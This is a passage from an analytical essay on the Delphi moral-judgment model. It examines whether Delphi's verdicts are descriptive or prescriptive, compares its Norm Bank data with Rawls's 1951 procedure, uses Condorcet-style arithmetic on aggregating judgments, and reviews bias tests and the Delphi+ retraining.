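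Later researchers have kept the idea of a moral component, but some have changed what it returns. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), a system that asks users for missing context, still uses Delphi's verdicts. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) replaces the single verdict with separate classifiers for care, fairness, authority and sanctity. Each one scores a language model's answers between 0 and 1, and training pushes the model toward higher scores.

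*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes giving an agent a separate "moral judge". When the agent breaks a moral obligation, the judge names the obligation and the fact that gave rise to it, and the agent uses this feedback to correct its reasoning. That would address the philosophy students' complaint about missing reasons. But the judge could be a person or a group instead of a model.

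These are research systems and do not show that any company uses a separate moral model in a product. Chatbot developers commonly train the main model to avoid harm. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning in language models, found that this safety training sometimes overrode a prompt's instructions about which moral priorities to follow, especially if the required answer resembled direct harm. A model can therefore seem reliable in familiar cases and still fail when it has to weigh one value against another. This supports the builders' view that general safety training leaves gaps, but for deployed systems *CORDA* recommends external safety policies, institutional limits and governance.

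## The claim that Delphi describes morality without prescribing it

How a visitor or another program should use Delphi's verdict depends on what "it's wrong" means. The builders say the phrase describes moral opinion, while their critics say it tells people how to behave.

In their 2022 reply, Jiang and colleagues first distinguish two meanings of "normative". Philosophers use the word to mean prescriptive. Social scientists also use it for whatever most people in a population do, and in that sense it is normative not to abandon a baby. A common practice can still be one that people should not follow. Smoking indoors, for example, was once normal in much of the world, although it harmed other people in the room. The builders accept that Delphi picks up the dominant views in its data, but they deny that this commits them to calling those views correct.

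Jiang and colleagues argue mainly by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its researchers have asked thousands of people for their moral views and published the dominant answers by country or region. They do not endorse these answers or aim to create or reinforce norms. Jiang and colleagues propose reading Delphi's outputs in the same way. Anyone who claimed that people should obey the outputs would need additional arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not offer. They also say that people should not rely on Delphi's verdicts to decide what to do.

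### The critics' argument

Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi is prescriptive because making a moral judgment means ranking possible states of the world by how desirable they are. Someone who calls a person's lie wrong ranks a world in which that person tells the truth above one in which they lie, and is therefore saying how things ought to be.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critics' response, also accused the builders of setting out to create a "normative, judging machine". The published version argues that, whether or not the builders would want anyone to use Delphi this way, they built it to compute ethical judgments. Much of the builders' reply concerns intentions. This is a fair answer to the first version's accusation, but the published argument does not depend on what anyone intended.

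The critics accept that a representative collection of moral judgments could be useful for descriptive ethics. They say Delphi would then be a new way of measuring moral opinion, and its builders should compare it with established methods such as surveys, ethnographies and behavioral experiments. The builders used a survey as an analogy, but they tested Delphi on Norm Bank items and crowdworkers' ratings.

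### What the data record

The survey comparison works best for the training data. If a crowdworker writes that it's rude to run a blender at five in the morning, a researcher can record that opinion without agreeing with it. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues say they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments.

*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper about giving AI systems human values, makes a related point about training data in general. It relies on David Hume's observation that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Records of what people choose or prefer are factual, so adding more of them cannot settle what people ought to choose. The Norm Bank instead records opinions about what people ought to do, but "a crowdworker wrote that lying is wrong" is still a factual statement and does not entail that lying is wrong.

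A good survey also records how opinion divides, and the Norm Bank does this poorly. Its ETHICS scenarios leave out divisive cases by design. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations, or fewer than three per situation, and those rules may concern different actions.

Some of the original datasets contained more of this information. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral philosophy, notes that crowdworkers also labeled Social Chemistry's rules for expected cultural pressure and assumed legality. Scruples includes the distribution of Reddit users' votes on who was in the wrong in each anecdote. Delphi's builders used only the moral judgments from Social Chemistry's labels and took pairs of actions from Scruples instead of the anecdotes.

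### What "it's wrong" leaves out

Suppose 60 out of 100 people call an act wrong and 40 call it acceptable. A survey researcher would publish both figures, along with who the people were and when they answered. A model that returns the most common answer would output "it's wrong".

If opinion moved to 95 against 5, the verdict would stay the same, but if just 11 of the original 60 people changed their minds, it would switch to "it's acceptable".

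If 60 of 100 people call an act wrong, the other 40 can accept that count, but they can't accept that the act is wrong without giving up their own opinion. This is a good reason to treat "it's wrong" as more than a shortened survey result. The builders' own definitions classify "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive, and Delphi's verdicts have the same form. Some are more direct, such as "you shouldn't" for "driving your friend to the airport if you are drunk".

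Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that providing a moral judgment is normative "regardless of context". If a guidebook says it's rude to eat with the left hand in a certain country, readers understand this as a report of local custom, which the writer need not share. Some of Delphi's answers are similar. It returns "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam. For mowing the lawn, it returns "it's expected", which is normative mainly in the social scientists' sense.

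These answers are easy to read as descriptions because the user named a country or the verdict refers to custom. But neither the query "Killing a bear" nor the answer "it's wrong" specifies a population. The builders could have made such answers much easier to read as survey results by having the website display something like "most crowdworkers would probably call this wrong".

### How training treats disagreement

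Training can preserve the information that a single verdict leaves out. The training formula that Talat and colleagues give, known as the cross-entropy loss, penalizes a model for giving a low probability to a recorded answer. Suppose the training data contained all 100 judgments from the example, and the model gave "wrong" a probability of *q* and "acceptable" a probability of 1 − *q*. The average loss would be:

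−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

| Probability the model gives "wrong" | Average loss (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.6, the share of people who called the act wrong. A model that is almost certain of the majority view does much worse, because each of the 40 other answers adds a large penalty. In principle, this kind of training therefore rewards a model for reproducing the full spread of opinion that a survey would show.

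The builders sometimes deliberately kept disagreement in the data. For Delphi+, a later version trained further on queries from the website, they collected answers from at least three people per query and kept conflicting answers.

The spread of opinion is lost when Delphi shows only its most likely answer, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 both produce "it's wrong". The "discretionary" label does not solve this, because everyone could agree that a choice is up to the individual. The probabilities were available, however, and the story and game experiments used them. In 2022 the builders listed "distributional moral opinions" as a question for future work, and some later models return several values.

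Showing the probabilities would have helped only if they matched real disagreement. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, tested this with questions on social issues from ISideWith, a website that gives voting advice. He turned the questions into statements, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment", and had GPT-3.5 write variations of them. He compared Delphi's probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral" with the split among the site's American users.

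For a question with two sides, Rystrøm measured public disagreement as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people on one side. This gives 0 if everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. The 60/40 example scores 0.96, and a 95/5 split scores 0.19. If Delphi's probabilities worked like survey results, it should have been much less certain in the 60/40 case than in the 95/5 case.

Rystrøm found no relation between Delphi's uncertainty and public disagreement. His statistical test is weak because it gives each topic its own baseline, while public disagreement has only one value per topic. The baselines could therefore account for nearly all the variation in disagreement, leaving little for Delphi's uncertainty to explain. He also observed that Delphi was confident about most statements, whether or not the public was divided on them, which is better evidence.

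He also found that Delphi's answers were about 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' answers than to those of all users, and about 14 points further from Republicans' answers. Delphi's overconfidence may explain part of this. Suppose 60 percent of all users and 90 percent of one party agree with a statement. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent will be much closer to the party than to all users.

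Political questions are a hard test for a model that mostly learned about everyday conduct, and ISideWith's users are not a representative sample of Americans. Rystrøm's results still weaken the survey comparison, because Delphi's probabilities poorly matched how people divide on these questions. Displaying those probabilities would not have turned its verdicts into reliable survey results.

### Prescriptive standards in the tests

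Jiang and colleagues concede that they used prescriptive standards to evaluate Delphi. They used a majority vote to decide the correct answers in their test, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to look for bias against particular groups.

A majority vote may seem purely descriptive, since it reports which answer is most common. It becomes a standard of correctness when the researchers count every other answer as an error. In the test behind the 92.8 percent figure, three crowdworkers decided whether each of Delphi's verdicts was plausible. Suppose the raters come from the population in the 60/40 example, and each approves only a verdict they share. The chance that at least two of the three approve "it's wrong" is:

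0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Delphi would therefore lose the point about 35 percent of the time despite giving the most common answer. With a 95/5 split, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Real raters may have been more lenient, since a person can find a verdict plausible without agreeing with it. Either way, the test does not measure whether a model can predict that people will disagree.

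The builders defend these standards by saying that researchers cannot represent every viewpoint at once. For example, they say, the Declaration's ban on slavery excludes the opinions of people who support it. They call such exclusion an inherent property of any approach that trains on a large collection of many people's judgments. But a survey represents opposing viewpoints by giving each one a percentage, and training with cross-entropy loss pushes a model to do the same. The need to exclude some views arises mainly when the model has to give one answer.

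The good reasons to reject a model that endorses slavery are moral ones. If many crowdworkers were prejudiced against a group, a model that predicted their prejudice would accurately describe their views but still fail the human-rights test. The builders acknowledge some of this tension, describing their aims as "primarily descriptive", with allowances for counteracting social bias.

### How the wording changed

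| Version | What the model does | What "descriptive" means |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | makes moral decisions | judging particular situations, as opposed to stating abstract rules |
| 2022 | predicts moral judgments | stating facts about what people believe |
| 2025 | predicts the moral judgments of US participants | predicting people's judgments, as opposed to prescribing a "moral truth" |

The builders changed their definition of "descriptive" as well as their aim. In 2021 they used the word for people's judgments of particular situations, and their example of prescriptive ethics was the abstract rule "thou shalt not kill". By that definition, almost any verdict on a particular case is descriptive, including "you shouldn't". The 2022 definition is the usual one in philosophy, and it fits Delphi's verdicts less well.

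The builders also described the Norm Bank more modestly over time. In 2021 they called it a store of knowledge "of what is right and wrong", and by 2025 they called it a dataset of particular participants' judgments. The later description answers part of the criticism by making clear that Delphi predicts the opinions of a particular group. The main text of the 2025 article leaves out the comparison with the World Values Survey.

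The article still calls the Norm Bank a "moral textbook", a phrase that Talat and colleagues had criticized, arguing that descriptive models do not need textbooks. A metaphor proves little by itself, but the article also says that the performance of other models shows a need to teach AI systems explicitly, and suggests that they might learn "moral universals". The builders narrowed their claim about what Delphi does more than they narrowed their hopes for this kind of research.

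### Influence on readers and on other programs

Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers can publish facts about common moral beliefs without changing anyone's own beliefs. That is surely possible, but it may not always happen. They themselves cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's finding that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. An accurate report of what most people do could therefore change what readers think is right.

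The World Values Survey could have this effect too, so the fault is not unique to Delphi. But someone who reads a table of national percentages usually hasn't asked for a judgment on their own conduct, whereas a visitor to Delphi's website could describe something they were about to do and be told "it's wrong." The builders recognized that people tend to see intentions behind generated text. They warned visitors that the outputs were for research and stated on the website that nobody should use them as advice. Comparing Delphi with a survey cannot show whether those warnings worked, because that depends on how users behaved.

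Later researchers have found the descriptive approach useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, places Delphi among early attempts to treat morality as a prediction problem, testing whether a model can reproduce human judgments. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compare a language model's moral evaluations in several languages with data from the World Values Survey. This is close to the check that Talat and colleagues asked for, though on a different model.

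The survey comparison is a good reason to think that researchers can collect or predict moral opinions without endorsing them. But it does not show that Delphi's "it's wrong" is a report of opinion, and it fits the builders' plans for other programs even less well. They rule out using Delphi to prescribe human decisions, but propose that other AI systems use its verdicts. Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi's predictions as a standard for how their game-playing agent should behave, by making it learn less from actions that Delphi rated as bad.

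By the builders' own reasoning, that use requires an additional argument, which is sometimes easy to find. For instance, a company may want its chatbot to avoid remarks that most users would consider cruel, and predicting what users think would help. But the reason for following the prediction comes from the company's aims and its duties to its users, not from Delphi.

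## The appeal to Rawls and to the judgments of many people

Delphi's builders trained it on people's judgments of particular cases partly for an ethical reason. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues argued that society has not agreed on general moral principles, so researchers who built principles into a machine would impose their own values on others. They considered this "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". They also thought machines could not yet apply abstract rules well.

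People who judge actions by the good they produce and people who judge them by duties often disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. The ethical concern is serious because computer scientists have no special authority to settle that disagreement for everyone else. If a model learns from the judgments of "people at large", as the builders put it, the researchers don't have to pick a side.

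### The choices researchers still make

By 2025 the builders made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Jiang and colleagues wrote that learning from cases lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments", but added that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they had inevitably made some value-laden choices themselves. Yet they still wrote in the same article that learning from examples can "bypass" the problem if the examples are numerous enough and "carefully curated". Whoever curates the examples has to decide whose judgments to use and which ones to leave out.

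The builders first had to choose their sources. They added Social Bias Frames to counter racism and sexism. That was a good reason, but it was a moral one that came from the researchers. The 2022 paper acknowledges that goals such as equity can guide the selection of examples.

The researchers also had to choose labels. On free-form questions, Delphi picked the right one of its three labels 80.4 percent of the time. The researchers then merged "good" with "discretionary", because the line between them is often unclear for actions like eating apples, and the score rose to 93.5 percent. The merger makes sense for such actions but less sense for giving a kidney to a stranger, which most people would call good, while few would say the same of keeping both kidneys.

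Finally, the builders had to decide how to combine people's answers, and they chose majority votes for testing and a single verdict for display.

None of this amounts to writing a moral code, so the 2025 claim holds up reasonably well. A researcher who selects five datasets does not decide whether running a blender at five in the morning is rude. But the choice of datasets can affect thousands of verdicts at once, and it is harder for outsiders to notice than a written principle, which anyone can read and object to.

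### Rawls's procedure of 1951

The builders traced their method to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide which of several competing interests should come first. He compared the problem to inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports beliefs. Logicians can test a proposed rule of evidence against the judgments that sensible people already make about evidence. Rawls wanted to test moral principles in a similar way, and his procedure has three stages:

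1. Identify a class of competent moral judges.
2. Collect their considered judgments about particular cases.
3. Find principles that "explicate" those judgments, meaning that anyone who applied the principles would reach the same verdicts.

Rawls's competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the ordinary facts of life and the particular facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and trying to allow for personal prejudices. Lastly, the judge must understand the interests at stake, through experience or imagination, and consider each as carefully as if it were the judge's own.

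Rawls did not define competent judges by their moral opinions, because he planned to use their verdicts as evidence for moral principles. Choosing judges who already accepted those principles would have made the argument circular. He also refused to define competence by race or class, a practice he regarded as a mark of ideology.

Even a competent judge's verdict counts as considered only under certain conditions:

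- The judge has nothing to fear or gain from the decision.
- The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult kind. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases.
- The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
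- The judge did not reach the verdict by systematically applying an ethical principle, which would again make the test circular.

The third stage produces the principles. They must be general, few and expressible in ordinary language, and they must reproduce the considered judgment in each case. Rawls saw no point in an explication that needed a separate principle for every case.

He illustrated this with the Inquisition, whose defenders argued that heretics endangered other people's salvation. One of Rawls's proposed principles allows denying one person's claim for the sake of another's only if there is good evidence that the two claims would substantially interfere with each other. The inquisitors had no such evidence, so their persecution was unjust. The principle gives a reason for this verdict, and a critic can challenge either the principle or the facts.

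Matching people's judgments was only the first of Rawls's four tests for a principle. Competent judges must also be able to accept it after open criticism and discussion, it must help to settle cases that people find difficult, and it must sometimes prevail over a judgment that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that the person could not have changed by choosing differently, but many withdraw the blame when someone points this out. Jiang and colleagues date the idea of correcting judgments with principles to Rawls's 1971 book, but the fourth test already contained a version of it in 1951.

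### How the Norm Bank compares

Jiang and colleagues summarize Rawls's procedure as presenting "moral situations and dilemmas to various people" and looking for common patterns in their answers. This summary covers part of the third stage but omits most of the first two. Rawls selected both the judges and the judgments, and he preferred ordinary cases to dilemmas.

| What Rawls asks for | What the Norm Bank has |
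|---|---|
| Informed, reasonable and sympathetic judges | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk |
| Judges with nothing to gain or fear | Crowdworkers judging strangers' conduct |
| Actual conflicts of interest | Real disputes, invented stories and bare actions |
| An inquiry in which every side has its say | A short text, often from one side |
| Agreement across times and places | Uncontroversial cases in ETHICS, but no such filter overall |
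| Principles that an ordinary person can apply | A trained model that returns verdicts |

The Norm Bank does well on some of these points. Crowdworkers had no personal stake in whether a stranger had been rude, and most of the cases concern familiar situations. Many posts on "Am I the Asshole?" also describe real conflicts. However, the writer of each post tells only one side of the story, and a crowdworker could not ask the other person what happened.

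Moral Stories comes close to the circularity that Rawls wanted to avoid. Crowdworkers wrote each action to follow or break a given rule, and Delphi's builders labeled the action good or bad accordingly. Rawls allowed a common-sense rule, such as keeping promises, to play some part in a considered judgment, but in Moral Stories the rule determines the label, so the label is not independent evidence that the rule is sound.

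### Whose judgments the data contain

The Norm Bank's crowdworkers were mainly educated, white Americans, though less is known about those who worked on Scruples and ETHICS. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, the creators of those datasets reported little about the workers except that they came from Mechanical Turk. Large studies have found that the site's American workers are younger and better educated than the general population, have lower incomes, and are more likely to be Democrats.

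The situations also came from a narrow range of people. Talat and colleagues point out that all five source datasets drew at least some of their material from Reddit. Reddit's users therefore had a large influence on which situations appeared in the data for crowdworkers to judge.

Rawls required judges to know the facts of a case and to understand what the interests involved mean to the people who have them. He would not have disqualified a judge for being white or American, but these requirements are difficult to meet when the people involved follow customs the judge has never encountered. Delphi, for instance, accepts eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it rude. This error is probably due more to missing knowledge than to moral disagreement, since most Americans who learned about the custom would agree that a guest should respect it.

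A more varied group of crowdworkers could correct errors of this kind. The builders suggested in 2022 that researchers could collect judgments from people in particular countries or speakers of particular languages to find out which judgments each community shares. Someone would then have to decide which community's judgments a given program should use. The builders say society should decide whether machines follow universal standards or local beliefs.

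They also cite research in experimental philosophy that found people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. If moral judgments were equally stable, it would matter less that the crowdworkers came from a narrow group. But philosophical intuitions cover many subjects besides morality, such as what counts as knowledge, and other research has found that moral priorities vary with age, education and politics.

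### The principles Delphi picked up

Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır, of the National Research Council Canada, wanted to know whether Delphi had learned general principles from its individual cases. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, they adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. Because Delphi is sensitive to wording, they phrased many of the statements in ten different ways and averaged the results.

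| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Importance of social ties, individual rights, and purity or religion | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Equal concern for everyone, and willingness to cause harm for a greater good | Full agreement with equal concern, no agreement with causing harm |

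Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi's morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of its training data. Earlier studies had found that American liberals put care and fairness above the other three moral foundations, while conservatives value all five about equally. The resemblance suggests but does not establish that the pattern came from the crowdworkers behind these datasets. Nobody had reported their political views, and Delphi may have absorbed some of the pattern from the Reddit material or from T5's original training.

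These results bear on the neutrality argument. Delphi ranked loyalty last even though nobody at the Allen Institute decided that it should, so in that sense the builders did keep their own principles out. But someone who considers loyalty to family among the most important duties would still be using a model with different priorities, whether or not the builders chose them.

The pattern also had exceptions. Delphi rejected every questionnaire statement that allowed harm for a greater good, but it approved of pulling a switch so that a runaway streetcar would kill one worker instead of five. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. Many people give the same pair of answers, so Delphi's answers may accurately reflect human inconsistency.

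Other inconsistencies look less human. Across ten prompts for each statement, Delphi fully agreed that an action in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong, but scored only 3.5 out of 10 for the same claim about religious tradition. It also called 11 of 16 breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. The 330 people in the original study saw almost nothing wrong with such behavior, rating it 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Even a broad view of morality that includes manners should match what people say.

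Fraser and colleagues had also expected Delphi to accept the disgusting but harmless acts in five stories, because people who base morality on autonomy usually do. Delphi condemned the acts in all five, including one in which a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it.

The questionnaires were designed for people, and different phrasings might have produced different scores. Still, Delphi does not seem to have learned an explication in Rawls's sense. It has general tendencies, but researchers had to infer them from hundreds of answers, and the tendencies do not reliably predict its next verdict. Fraser and colleagues argue that this matters more for a model than for a person, and they quote another critic of crowdsourced machine ethics: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy."

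### Whether averaging approaches moral truth

Jiang and colleagues argue that their method is useful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, refining and filtering common sense may lead toward them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. If morality is a human construct, the method can still give a representative and consistent picture of the beliefs people share.

The hope of approaching the truth rests on individual errors partly canceling out. When many people guess how many marbles are in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is often closer to the true number than most of the individual guesses. Rawls expected something similar of his judges, writing that individual predilections would tend to cancel out across many people and cases.

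For questions with two possible answers, the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when a majority can be trusted. Suppose that 101 judges vote independently and that each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability:

Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, which is far worse than a single judge.

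The theorem cannot show that a crowd's moral views are correct, because it assumes that each question has a right answer and that people find it more often than not. Talat and colleagues reject the first assumption for moral questions, which they say differ in kind from questions like how much an ox weighs. The second assumption fails wherever most people share a prejudice. Their example is the hostility toward Roma people that majorities hold in some parts of Europe.

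Shared prejudice also undermines independence. If judges make different mistakes for different reasons, their mistakes tend to cancel. If they all grew up with the same prejudice, one judge's mistake makes it likelier that the others have made it too. Suppose that a prejudice affects 30 percent of the questions:

| Questions | Share of all questions | One judge is right | Majority of 101 is right |
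|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the prejudice | 70% | 75% | nearly always |
| Affected by the prejudice | 30% | 25% | almost never |
| All | 100% | 60% | about 70% |

Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 percent to about 70. Adding more judges would not help, because the majority would only become more likely to be wrong on the questions the prejudice affects. Mistakes on those questions are also the most likely to harm an unpopular group.

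Rawls's first two stages can be seen as an attempt to avoid this problem. He required judges to examine their own biases and to consider other people's interests as if they were their own, hoping to select verdicts that were more likely to be right. The Norm Bank keeps his large number of judgments but drops most of the selection. It also has far fewer than 101 judges per case, so most of the averaging happens across situations that the model treats as similar.

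The builders also consider the possibility that morality is a human construct. If it is, no right answer is needed, and a crowd's views can be worth knowing simply because people hold them. But Delphi does not match what the builders describe, because its crowdworkers were not representative and its answers were not consistent.

Even an accurate account of people's moral judgments would not settle what a machine should do. Fraser and colleagues mention the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which most participants preferred that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes. A larger sample would have given a more precise measure of that preference without making it a good rule for cars.

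### Conflicting judgments and public debate

The first Delphi paper presented the diversity of its crowdsourced judgments as an advantage. Talat and colleagues answer that this makes sense only for a descriptive project, in which researchers expect people to disagree. From a normative standpoint, they say, conflicting judgments are "incommensurable", meaning that there is no common scale for combining them. They argue that a single moral framework built from such judgments would contradict itself.

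The builders reply that moral theory always starts from inconsistent intuitions. Most people believe that lying is wrong and that hurting a loved one is wrong, and these beliefs conflict when only a lie would spare the loved one's feelings. Philosophers respond by looking for a principle that explains when one consideration outweighs the other, or by deciding that one of the intuitions was mistaken. However, the builders concede that Delphi does not resolve its contradictions as moral theory requires.

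The reply shows that the critics' argument is too strong as a general claim. If conflicting judgments could never contribute to a moral framework, Rawls's procedure would fail, and so would much of moral philosophy. But the concession matters a great deal for Delphi, because Rawls set aside judgments on which competent people were divided and let a well-supported principle overrule some of the rest, while Delphi's training does neither. If eight people in the data would excuse a white lie and five would not, the model learns the more common answer, even if the five have the better argument.

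In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose a framework that would include the missing step. It centers on a computational version of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of revising judgments and principles against each other until they fit. Researchers would use it to study human moral judgment and to guide the design of AI systems. A collection like the Norm Bank could provide judgments for this process, although Rawls's conditions would exclude many of them. The principles would have to come from elsewhere, as would decisions about whether to revise a judgment or a principle when the two conflict.

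The critics' remaining objection is that ethics depends on people being able to argue with each other. Talat and colleagues describe a moral framework derived from existing judgments as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities but gives nobody a vote or a chance to reply. Rawls's procedure supports them, since he required principles to win acceptance through free criticism and open discussion, and the crowdworkers never discussed anything with each other. The builders can answer that they meant Delphi to inform such discussions, since they left the final decisions to society.

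Delphi's answers about abortion would have contributed little to a discussion. For "Aborting a baby", an early version returned "It's murder", which drew angry press coverage. By version 1.0.4, the answer was "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues compare this with a 2021 Pew poll in which 59 percent of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent said it should be illegal in all or most. The poll asked a slightly different question, about the law, but both of Delphi's answers would clearly have offended millions of people. Neither came with a reason, so anyone who disagreed had no argument to respond to.

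## Combining learned judgments with fixed principles

By 2022 Delphi's builders were arguing that a moral model would need general principles as well as examples. They had started from examples partly because they thought machines were bad at applying abstract rules.

### Why rules or examples alone fall short

In the 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that humans can follow abstract directives, while AI, "at least in its current form, cannot". By 2025 they said only that applying abstract rules in complex situations was "challenging" for AI.

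The builders argued that rules can conflict, as with a white lie, and that a list of rules often gives no way to settle the conflict. They also pointed to the history of AI. Early researchers tried to write out intelligence as logical rules, but their programs failed when faced with the variety of the real world. Most of the later successes came from programs that learned from examples.

The history is good evidence against coding a separate rule for every situation. It is weaker evidence against giving a language model a principle in plain English, because such a model has already learned a good deal about what the words refer to. Examples also don't remove the problem of conflicting rules. A crowdworker can decide whether a particular lie was justified, but the model still has to generalize from that decision to the next lie.

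Delphi often misjudged how added details should affect its verdict. It returned "wrong" for "performing genocide" but "okay" for performing genocide "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues explain that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions could reverse the verdict on a terrible one. Delphi also called torturing a cat "in secret" "cruel" but torturing it "if others don't see it" "okay", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

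Delphi also had trouble with numbers. It called practicing the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 in the afternoon but "rude" at 12:30. Any rule about noise needs a cutoff, but few people would put it at midday. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, reported that Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" and objected only at $15 billion.

Nothing in Delphi's training required its answers to be consistent, so a model could score above 90 percent on the Norm Bank and still give contradictory answers to two versions of the same question.

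### Working from both ends

The builders took their remedy from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that moral theory has to "work from both ends", with principles and judgments correcting each other. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

For example, someone might believe that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. Most people would resolve this conflict by keeping the judgment and weakening the principle. But someone who believes in equal treatment, and who also feels that a woman should earn less than a man for the same work, ought to give up the judgment. Under this method, either belief can change. A person weighs the reasons for each, revises one, and then checks whether the revision conflicts with their other beliefs.

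Jiang and colleagues wanted principles mainly to protect against prejudices that many crowdworkers share. They acknowledged that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had already recommended that robots combine learned judgments with rules, and that Delphi itself did not carry out both parts of Rawls's method. They then built Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid to come closer to that method.

### The human-rights test

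To measure bias in Delphi, the researchers combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 descriptions of people, such as "women", "homeless people" and "people from North Korea". This produced 8,094 statements of the form "women have the right to equal pay". The researchers assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration and counted any disagreement from Delphi as evidence of bias.

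Delphi got 1.30 percent of the statements wrong. When Jiang and colleagues added "should" to the statements, as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.19 percent. They suggest that the model had learned that people aspire to more equality than the world has.

The result also shows that some of the test's wording is ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to" some freedom can be a moral claim or a claim about North Korean law, and disagreeing with the legal claim may be correct. The about 15 errors that remained with "should" are therefore better evidence of prejudice. Some of them concerned homeless people and people from North Korea. The researchers also note that some errors may come from misunderstood language, which they could not separate from bias.

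The table below gives the results for the original wording, without "should". The error counts are calculated from the researchers' published percentages and the total of 8,094 statements.

| Group | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 30 errors (6.07%) | 10 errors (2.02%) |
| Continent of origin | 9 (2.96%) | 7 (2.30%) |
| Country of origin | 46 (1.81%) | 28 (1.10%) |
| Politics | 2 (1.05%) | 1 (0.53%) |
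| Nationality | 7 (0.97%) | 2 (0.28%) |
| Race and ethnicity | 5 (0.63%) | 1 (0.13%) |
| Disability | 4 (0.39%) | 4 (0.39%) |
| Religion | 1 (0.22%) | 2 (0.44%) |
| Appearance | 1 (0.20%) | 0 |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0 | 0 |
| All | 105 (1.30%) | 55 (0.68%) |

Some of Delphi's errors concerned privileged groups, such as wealthy, beautiful or non-disabled people. The researchers suggest that writers seldom mention these traits except to criticize privilege, so the model may have learned to associate the words with criticism.

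### Delphi+

Delphi+ was the first attempt at a remedy. The researchers selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the public demo. Roughly 13,000 were about gender, 16,000 about race and 30,000 about other social identities, such as religion and nationality. Crowdworkers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new model on these answers and the Norm Bank.

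Delphi+ made about half as many errors as Delphi on the human-rights test, 0.68 percent instead of 1.30. When the statements included "should", the rate fell from 0.19 to 0.14 percent, or from about 15 errors to 11. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed. Errors on the 456 statements about religion rose from one to two. The fall from 30 to 10 errors for socioeconomic status is much harder to attribute to chance.

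The test is too easy to show much about some of the prejudices that most worried the researchers. Delphi had already made no gender errors on it, so the 13,000 additional queries about gender could not improve its score. A model can also answer that Black people have a right to equal pay and still give a prejudiced response to a query like "black people walking towards you at night", one of the researchers' examples of what visitors typed.

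It is also unclear in what sense Delphi+ combines two approaches. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues say the method "is still bottom-up", because crowdworkers supplied the new answers. They call it an approximation of a top-down measure because they chose the queries to fill gaps in the Norm Bank. Their concern for equality guided their choice of questions, but the method had no principle for overruling the answers. If most of the crowdworkers had shared a prejudice, the additional training would have strengthened it.

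### How Delphi-Hybrid works

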